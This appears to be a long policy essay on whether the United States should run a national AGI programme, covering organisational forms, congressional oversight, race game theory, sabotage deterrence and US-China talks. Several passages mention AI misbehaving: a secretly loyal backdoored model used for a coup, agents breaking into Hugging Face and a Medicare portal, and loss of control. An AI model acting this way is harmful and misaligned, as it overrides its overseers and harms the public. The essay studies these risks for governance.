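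Suppose that Alphaland's lead lets it keep improving its AGI, so that each user gains twice as much as a user in Betaland. After five years its 20% is worth as much as 40% would be in Betaland, and Alphaland stays ahead for as long as its AGI remains twice as good. So the dispute depends largely on whether the first country's quality advantage lasts. Earlier technologies such as the steam engine offer limited guidance, because they could not design better versions of themselves. AGI might also do some of the work of the skilled people whom Ding considers important. His theory explains long-run economic leadership better than it does a short period in which one country might have a decisive military advantage.

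RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies the diffusion argument to American policy. It argues that security officials are treating competition with China as a sprint, which the first country to introduce AGI will win within a few years, when they should be preparing for a marathon of diffusion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), published from testimony to a House committee, supports the view that China is pursuing diffusion, stating that its policymakers aim to use AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services and are not trying to achieve AGI.

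Webster (2025) points out in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that the choice of strategy depends on beliefs about the technology. If AGI is about to bring profound disruption, he thinks the United States should go all out to acquire it. If AI resembles the dot-com bubble, he thinks the country should do nearly the opposite and avoid overbuilding. Kahl and Mitre take a middle position in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They count at least five races with China, including one to innovate and others to bring AI into the economy and the national security agencies. A country that came first in only one could still lose overall.

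A programme to spread AI should also have to show that it adds something. Software companies already have good reason to sell to banks and large manufacturers. Public help would matter more for small firms, rural schools and town councils, which pay less and often can't judge what they are being sold. Chessen and Martell expect critics to say that narrow schemes would be cheaper than a national programme, and answer that such schemes would not transform the whole economy. They may be right, but narrow schemes are easier to test and cancel.

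Local advice is cheap compared with a training run. Ten AI advisers in each of about 3,100 counties, at $150,000 each a year, would cost roughly $4.7 billion annually, less than 4% of Apollo's cost when scaled to today's economy. The government would find it harder to recruit 31,000 qualified people than to pay them. The Mercatus Center observes that the researchers who design new models are unlikely to want to install them at a midsize civil engineering firm in Alabama. A programme to invent new AI would hire those researchers, but a programme to spread its use would have to train a different and much larger group of people, starting several years before it needed them.

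## Who would run a national programme, and who would hold it to account?

A government could pay for a national AGI programme and leave private companies in charge of the models, or it could take over the companies. Taking more control requires more legal power and leaves fewer outsiders who know enough about the technology to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Five ways to organise it

| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides on release | Staff and compute | Legal powers needed |
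|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with competing companies | The companies, with a licence for the government | The companies, unless a contract or regulator can stop them | The companies' own | Ordinary procurement law and money from Congress |
| Public-private consortium | The members, in shares they negotiate | A joint board | Companies lend staff and pool some chips | Protection from antitrust law |
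| Merged project under government direction | The government, or a body it controls | The official in charge | Teams and chips from several companies | Almost certainly a new law, including a way to stop rival projects |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The companies' chips, and whichever employees stay | An act of Congress and compensation for the owners |
| Publicly owned laboratory | The government | An agency or public board | New hires, and chips it buys or rents | A founding law and long-term funding |

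Contracts would disrupt the industry least, and the government could drop a company that fell behind. But the government and the company may disagree about how the government may use the model. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran, as Segal recounts.

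A programme run through contracts also needs someone to decide whether a company may release what it has built. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three proposals from industry leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, with voluntary reviews at first. Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

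In a consortium, companies would work together and share the results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they should be able to profit from taking part, because the government needs willing partners. Rivals that share plans can break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, lets the government approve voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims, but no such law could make them share their best ideas.

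A merged project would put the leading teams under one management. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a successful national project to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere, partly by absorbing friendly projects, but leaves the legal route open. The Defense Production Act might provide one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that, if the act is read literally, the president could force companies to accept defence contracts and could control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

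A president would need Congress's approval to nationalise AI companies. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Woodrow Wilson acted under a law when he took over the railways in 1917, and the government returned them in 1920. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which would be enormous, given that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November offering by selling a small part of the company. Researchers could also resign after a takeover.

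Nationalising AI companies still has supporters. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that something as dangerous as AI cannot be left to oligarchs. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in The Guardian in August that they would consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market, since the laboratories would still be valuable to society. That would also be the cheapest time to buy. Adam Thierer rejects central control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for it.

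A public laboratory would build its own models and leave the companies alone. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for AI that the public pays for, can use and governs through accountable bodies, but accepts that public systems might struggle to compete. Catching up with the companies would be a much harder problem than pay, which need not be an obstacle. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, but a private partner runs it and employs the staff, so they are outside the federal pay scale.

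Governments can also gain control without ownership, using the wide set of policy levers described in *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024). It is also possible for a government to own part of a company but not control it. Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake would bring in money if the companies prospered, but would not by itself let the government stop a release.

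### Operation Warp Speed

The best recent example of contracts with competing companies is Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme that the Trump administration launched in May 2020. A pharmaceutical executive, Moncef Slaoui, chose the candidates and an Army general, Gustave Perna, ran the logistics. They backed six main vaccines that used three technologies.

| Company | Type of vaccine | US commitment by August 2020 | US authorisation |
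|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | None |

These commitments came to nearly $11 billion, and the programme's budget grew to about $18 billion by late 2020. The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer took no American money for development, and the government promised to pay only for doses that regulators had authorised. Moderna also received money for its trials and manufacturing, which taxpayers would have lost if the vaccine had failed. Companies made doses while the trials were still running so they could ship them as soon as the results came in.

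The first authorisation came less than seven months after the launch, but deliveries were slower. The programme had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, and the companies had released fewer than 70 million by the end of that month. Backing three technologies in parallel clearly worked, though. A government that had backed only protein vaccines, the most established of the three, would have had no vaccine until July 2022.

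The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), by the economist Sebastien Laye, proposes something similar for AI. The government would set definitions and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate compute, protect the laboratories from spies and form partnerships with allies. Laye is certain that this would produce AI able to speed up AI research tenfold within a year, but gives no estimate of the cost.

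Advance purchase works best when companies hesitate to build something because they are unsure anyone will buy it. Frontier developers don't have that doubt about general-purpose models, but they might have it about a product such as AI that repairs old software in rural hospitals. A government could promise $2 billion for a product that passed an independent test and pay nothing if none did.

Warp Speed also left it to the Food and Drug Administration, rather than the people working to deliver vaccines quickly, to decide whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use. In October 2020 the agency insisted on about two months of safety data after the last dose, despite White House objections, which ruled out an authorisation before the presidential election. The United States has no such regulator for AI. If it copied Warp Speed's contracts without creating one, the companies and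 the officials paying them would judge their own work.

### How likely is a government-led project?

Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely it was that a government-led project would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. The participants had to assume that somebody in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035. The results appeared in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, published in 2025 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

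A programme counted as "government-led" only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and got the finished model to use as it chose. Buying a model after a company had built it did not count.

| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates or merges two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds it under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
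| The government nationalises a project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |
| **Any government-led project** | **34%** |

The participants favoured a consortium mainly because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner. One also noted that a consortium might need only coordination from the government, not money, so Congress would have less to approve. The participants thought government laboratories were too far behind in compute and talent. If a government-led project succeeded, they estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. The Pentagon has a larger budget than the Department of Energy but fewer supercomputers, and its involvement could exclude the many foreign researchers at leading companies.

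Participants disagreed widely. The policy experts' estimates averaged 40% and the forecasters' averaged 28%. Participants also gave ranges meant to be right nine times out of ten, and the average range ran from 11% to 61%. One of the most sceptical participants ended with a range of 0% to 35%. After three hours of discussion, participants' final estimates were close to their first ones.

The historical evidence was also inconclusive. The organisers showed participants data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects and 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, but only 23% of the historically important AI models. Weighting all the categories equally implied a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, though most stayed well below 59%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced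 AI Development* recommends preparing for both public and private development, which is sensible given how far apart the answers were. Laye, by contrast, wrote that the exercise had confirmed a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but a one-in-three chance of a government-led project does not support that conclusion.

Events since then have mostly strengthened the sceptics' case. Four participants had warned that companies might reach AIR-10 before the government got organised. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is well short of tenfold and a slightly different measure, but the company did this without a national project. Trump said on 28 September that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He was more open to the government buying shares, as it had with 10% of Intel, but a minority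 stake would not meet the workshop's test.

One participant thought a sudden disaster might lead to nationalisation. It would probably have to be much worse than the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since Trump ruled out nationalisation two months later.

Some evidence points the other way. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will use coercive powers against an American AI company, so 3% for legal compulsion may be a little low. Under the voluntary review of frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, which makes control by the security agencies more plausible too. Overall, 34% looks too high for the current administration, but the forecast runs to 2035, with two more presidential elections before then.

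### The danger of a single project

Merging the country's AGI projects could give a few officials or executives more power than any democracy has ever allowed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how this might happen. Competing companies have reason to scrutinise each other's models, and to sell their own good models widely because a rival will if they don't. A single project could keep its best system to itself, so everyone else would have to check its claims with weaker AI. It would also work closely with the president, which would make the project and the government less independent of each other.

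The most alarming possibility is that somebody inside the project might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. If there were several developers, outside experts with comparable models might discover this, but if there were only one, most of the people able to discover it would work for the project. An official who controlled such a model could use it to plan a coup, or to run agencies in place of human staff who would have refused an illegal order.

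Private development also concentrates power. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that scattered development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Citizens can at least vote against a president, a check that outsiders don't have on a company's chief executive. The danger of a single project is therefore a reason to ask what would restrain it, and how well the same restraints would work on a company.

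### Dividing the authority

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a centralised project a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train new models or expand the capabilities of existing ones. An internal audit team would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff could raise objections through a representative who protected their anonymity, and the project would have to record and resolve each one.

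She also wants a fast channel for emergencies, based on the CRITIC system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Such speed would be valuable if a model began behaving dangerously overnight.

A board's independence depends on its members' job security. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect senior officials from dismissal, so a president might replace members who voted to delay a model. OpenAI has a comparable private arrangement. Under the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a safety committee of its nonprofit parent holds an "effective approval right" over the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has this right, including the power to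 halt a release. This veto is hard to rely on because nobody has seen the committee use it.

Splitting the work between organisations would be a stronger safeguard. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the agency because the two jobs conflicted. An AGI programme could separate these roles from the start, with one agency funding models and another deciding on their release. Forethought suggests a further split, in which many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could also be barred from lobbying and from investing in media companies.

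### Oversight by Congress

Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, but it closely supervised the bomb's later development. In 1946 it created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the Atomic Energy Commission by law to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could ask about secret work before it was finished. Over time, however, the committee became one of the most enthusiastic promoters of nuclear power.

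The same could happen to an AI committee if its members mainly wanted data centres in their districts. Rotating the members, reserving seats for opponents of the programme, and giving the committee its own technical staff with security clearances would help. Congress's strongest tool is its control of money, because a project that needs new chips every year also needs new funding every year. That control would weaken if the project could pay for itself by selling AI.

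Congress can also set an end date for the programme. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a government-led project among democracies, under an explicitly temporary arrangement. A law that expired after five years would require supporters to persuade Congress again, although Congress would find it difficult to refuse renewal if the government had come to depend on the project's models.

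### Published rules

A programme could publish the rules its models follow, such as a ban on helping any official defy a court order. Employees and judges could then check the models' behaviour against those rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar documents for their models. The rules would need to apply to the versions that soldiers and intelligence officers use, since those could do most to help somebody seize power.

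The current administration does not plan to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models that companies agreed to in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A source told her that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It reportedly limits developers' own staff from using a model during the review, which might be useful, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows that limit. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, calls the private process a de facto licensing regime. Since Trahan and Thierer both object to the secrecy despite disagreeing about regulation, the government should probably publish at least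 the definitions and the appeals process.

### Independent inspection

Someone also has to check that the published rules describe the real models. AVERI, an auditing institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI. In its founding framework, AVERI argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditors also need to keep some information secret from the companies. In a recent arrangement MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare a model for them.

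Inspecting a company is easier than inspecting the government that employs the inspector. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A judge later found that eight of the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. Inspectors of an AGI project would be better protected if Congress or the courts appointed some of them, several institutions paid them, and they could report to Congress without the project's permission.

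### Security and caution against rival checks

The best arguments for a single project are security and caution. The government could concentrate its guards and counterintelligence officers on one organisation, and thieves would have fewer systems to break into. The project's managers would have no domestic rival, so they could delay a model without losing customers.

If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through haste, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. A single project would be safer in this respect unless its own risk were nearly five times that of a typical company. Its risk might well be lower than a typical company's if its managers used the time they gained from having no rivals. But they would also lose the safety research that rivals publish and the faults that rivals find in each other's models, and one bad decision would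 affect the whole national effort.

The security advantage of a single project is uncertain, because it would attract more determined spies and, if it became very large, would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to protect. The government could instead require several companies to meet the same high security standard and help them do it. A regulator could also reduce haste among domestic developers by holding them all to the same tests, which would remove much of the reward for skipping tests.

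Forethought's researchers guess that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress their uncertainty. Their view seems right for now. Common security rules and a regulator of model releases can provide most of the gains from a single project, but no set of internal checks fully replaces a competitor with its own experts and model. As the researchers point out, a government can abandon a policy of restraint whenever it likes, whereas companies have to compete.

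The case for a merger would be stronger if five companies were about to build something none of them could control and regulation had failed to slow them down, because a merger might then be the quickest way to stop them. Congress would do better to write the law for a merger in advance and include the board, the inspectors and the end date, because a president who had just taken over every leading AI laboratory would have little reason to ask for these limits.

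## Would a national programme start or worsen a race?

American companies are already racing one another to build AGI. A national programme could add a race between governments, backed by their militaries and intelligence agencies. Whether that is worth the risk depends mainly on how much the winner would gain and how much haste could harm everyone, including the winner.

### The case for moving first

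If AGI brings a lasting first-mover advantage, a state that holds back may end up subordinate to a rival that does not. It might have to buy its medicines, software and weapons on the rival's terms, and give way in disputes because the rival could cut off supplies. A government that expects this has a reason to race even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

This argument has been influential. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many American policymakers came to believe after ChatGPT's release that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. They tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. In the RAND exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who believed in first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response.

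Much depends on whether a lead helps the leader pull further ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses this test to distinguish lasting dominance from a temporary gain. Suppose AI doubles in ability every four months in two countries, and one country is four months ahead. Its AI will always be twice as good as its rival's. If its better AI also speeds up its research, so that ability doubles every three months, its AI will be four times as good after a year and eight times as good after two. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores scenarios in which ever faster growth gives one country more than 99% of world output. A rival that can steal the leader's models would not fall behind like this.

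Even a huge lead in AGI might not let a country coerce a nuclear power. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI would let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test the plan, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser of the race would have to worry much more about economic dependence than about conquest.

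### How AGI might turn into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It concludes that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. CNAS names five ways a country could gain or lose power. The illustrative examples in the table are not from CNAS.

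| Mechanism | How the first country might gain | How it might gain little, or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Research and office work become much cheaper | Factories and power plants cannot keep up |
| Influence over the world's information | People everywhere rely on its AI for answers | Other governments distrust it and use something else |
| New military capabilities | Its cyber weapons and planning improve | Rivals copy them or fall back on nuclear deterrence |
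| Misalignment or loss of control | It doesn't | The system harms its owner first |
| Political effects | Growth makes the government popular | Mass unemployment divides the country |

CNAS also wants the United States to rehearse situations in which it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Preparing to copy the technology makes sense only if a country that comes second could still catch up. China could copy American AGI too, so an American programme with poor security might end up funding AGI for both countries.

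### A prize nobody could control

The day after the US-China commission recommended its Manhattan-style programme, Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "suicide race". Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself. He says nobody has a reliable way to predict such a system, control it or give it human values, and a race would leave no time to find one. He wants the country to build "tool AI" for science, industry and defence instead.

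METR's findings at Anthropic give the first step some support, since AI is already speeding up AI research. But Tegmark is too confident about the last step. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute also fear that AI will advance beyond human control, but they say they are highly uncertain. Even a modest chance of losing control could outweigh the advantage of being first, so a government has reason to worry without being as certain as Tegmark.

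Supporters of a programme can reply that American restraint achieves little if China builds the same system anyway. The strength of that reply depends on the evidence that China is trying to build one.

### The evidence on China's intentions

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's report contained no evidence for this. In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which helped to justify a large military build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

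Better evidence has appeared since, and none of it shows a Chinese crash programme. In his Brookings testimony, Chan said that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. People who see a race can point to the state-backed institutes in Beijing and to companies such as DeepSeek, which do want AGI.

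The evidence in 2024 was too thin to justify the commission's top recommendation, and the public evidence is still fairly thin. Beijing could have changed its mind in secret. But a government that launches a crash programme because it wrongly believes its rival has one may cause the rival to start one.

### A racing game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries, one of which is certain to get AGI first. Each country can either race, developing AGI faster and with less care, or hold back.

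Suppose the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 20, because the loser can still use AGI once it spreads. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 75% chance. If either of them races, both lose c points, the average cost of the accidents, misuse or war that haste might cause. Each country's expected score is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
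|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | 40 − c |
| **Race** | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 points instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 50 points each, when they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

If c is 30, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 50 points, so it does better to hold back and get 60. Against a racing rival it should still race, because it gets 30 points by racing and 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains with two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other will help.

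The general condition for racing to be the best reply in every case is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A and B are the winner's and loser's points, and x is the chance that a country wins by holding back while its rival races. With these numbers the left side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Because c is an average, a small chance of disaster can be enough to exceed it. If a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000 points, c passes 20 as soon as racing makes the catastrophe more than 2% likely.

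Above 20, the choice depends on trust. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Compared with racing, holding back gains c − 20 points if the rival does the same and loses 20 if it does not. It is the better bet when q(c − 20) is greater than 20(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > 20/c.

A country has to be at least 67% sure of its rival when c is 30, but only 20% sure when c is 100. Evidence that AGI is dangerous can therefore partly replace trust, provided both governments believe it.

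In this version, racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, however large c is, because the rival has already created the whole danger. That seems wrong for AGI, since two hasty projects are probably more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending their model to include this added danger. If the loss is 30 with one racer and 55 with two, a country facing a racing rival gets 10 points by holding back and 5 by racing. Holding back is then the best reply whatever the rival does.

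Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn some income from ordinary AI. A country that holds back might earn more in the meantime, for instance by spending its money on putting existing AI to use. When c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint can last if holding back earns only about 1.1 points more per round than racing. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn 10 points more. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far off, though governments also see the least need for one then.

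### Root's model and what such games leave out

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a harsher game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Some room for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading appears only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

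In both models, a large enough shared danger can change the outcome. They differ on the effect of repeating the game, which can help in Abraham and colleagues' model because each country can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works only if cheating is visible. Root's game also includes the risk, omitted from the simpler model, that a programme will provoke attacks as well as a rival programme.

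Both results depend on the points the modellers assign, so neither is a forecast. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the stakes and the dangers, although the American and Chinese presidents may see them very differently. They also leave out any advantage of coming second, such as learning from the front-runner's mistakes.

When the game is applied to a national programme, its most serious omission is companies. In the game, a country can hold back simply by deciding to. If the US government declined to build AGI, several American companies would still be racing, and the government would have to restrain them before China could count the country as holding back. A single national project might be easier to slow down, if its managers wanted to.

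### Sabotage as a deterrent

Two months after his think tank asked the White House for AGI "moonshots", Eric Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which predicts that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A rival might secretly corrupt a training run or, at worst, bomb a data centre. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the expectation of sabotage would deter each side from trying for a monopoly.

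IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this prediction from a recommendation that often comes with it. The prediction is that China would act to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that the two countries should develop AI slowly together, with the threat of sabotage deterring either from cheating. Someone could accept the prediction and still find the recommendation far too dangerous.

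Most of the criticism comes from RAND, starting with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, that there would be no obvious threshold for attacking, and that each side would be close to paranoid about the other. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, in which peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

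Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

1. The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI and on early signs of misuse or loss of control.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
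4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to disrupt, which is also the aim of Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy.

The objections to physical attacks are convincing. Covert sabotage would be easier, but it is a poor deterrent because a developer may blame its own engineers for a failed training run. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence emerging in many small, uneven steps. If AI research sped up abruptly, promises not to attack would be harder to keep when they mattered most.

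A national programme would also remove two of the obstacles to sabotage that Mazarr describes. It would give a saboteur one main target instead of hundreds, and its launch or its largest training run could serve as the missing threshold for acting. A programme spread over several sites and companies would be less exposed, though harder to manage.

### Would an open, civilian programme alarm rivals less?

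Chessen and Martell think that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project would lower the risk of conflict with China. Apollo was a public, civilian programme, but it did not prevent a race. The Soviet Union approved its own crewed Moon landing in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. That race did little harm because the loser gave up only prestige, whereas a government that lost a race to AGI might fear for its security as well.

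Their essay would also give Chinese officials reasons to be suspicious. It says a national effort is essential to the Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance", and it praises Apollo for technology that helped the military as well as civilians. AGI would be even easier to put to military use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so outsiders could tell them apart only through intrusive inspections. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware for military systems.

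Openness could also help if it let the loser share more of the benefits. In the game above, raising the loser's score from 20 to 60 halves the reward for racing alone, so racing stops being the automatic choice once c passes 10 instead of 20. But Congress would then be paying for AGI and giving away part of the advantage, which Chessen and Martell do not propose.

Contributors to the same collection disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a fast and transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies that competitors are already cutting corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps makes a good case for transparency but a weaker one for speed, since rivals in a hurry have less reason to show each other their work.

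An Apollo-style programme would probably alarm China less than a secret military one, though the difference may be small unless Chinese officials could check what the programme was doing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

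Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a little more. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had said the leaders agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

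In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remains unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,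 2026).

The incident channel may be the most useful result. OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia this year, one of several break-ins that Parrack (2026) lists in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before such a crisis comes.

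None of this limits a race to AGI. The military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, and a country could comply with it while building AGI as fast as possible. Neither government has offered the other a way to verify that it is holding back, so the talks have probably done little to raise q.

### Could the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, who writes for Forethought, assumes the safety case for slowing down is sound and asks how much slowing down would harm national security. The proposal is to "pace" frontier research, which means running it below full speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while continuing to deploy AI widely.

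Parrack argues that the United States can pace its AI development without falling behind China, because its research lead is only a few months but its compute lead is equivalent to several years. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally able. The laboratory could therefore match Chinese progress with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Pacing would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft. It might not even delay them overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release.

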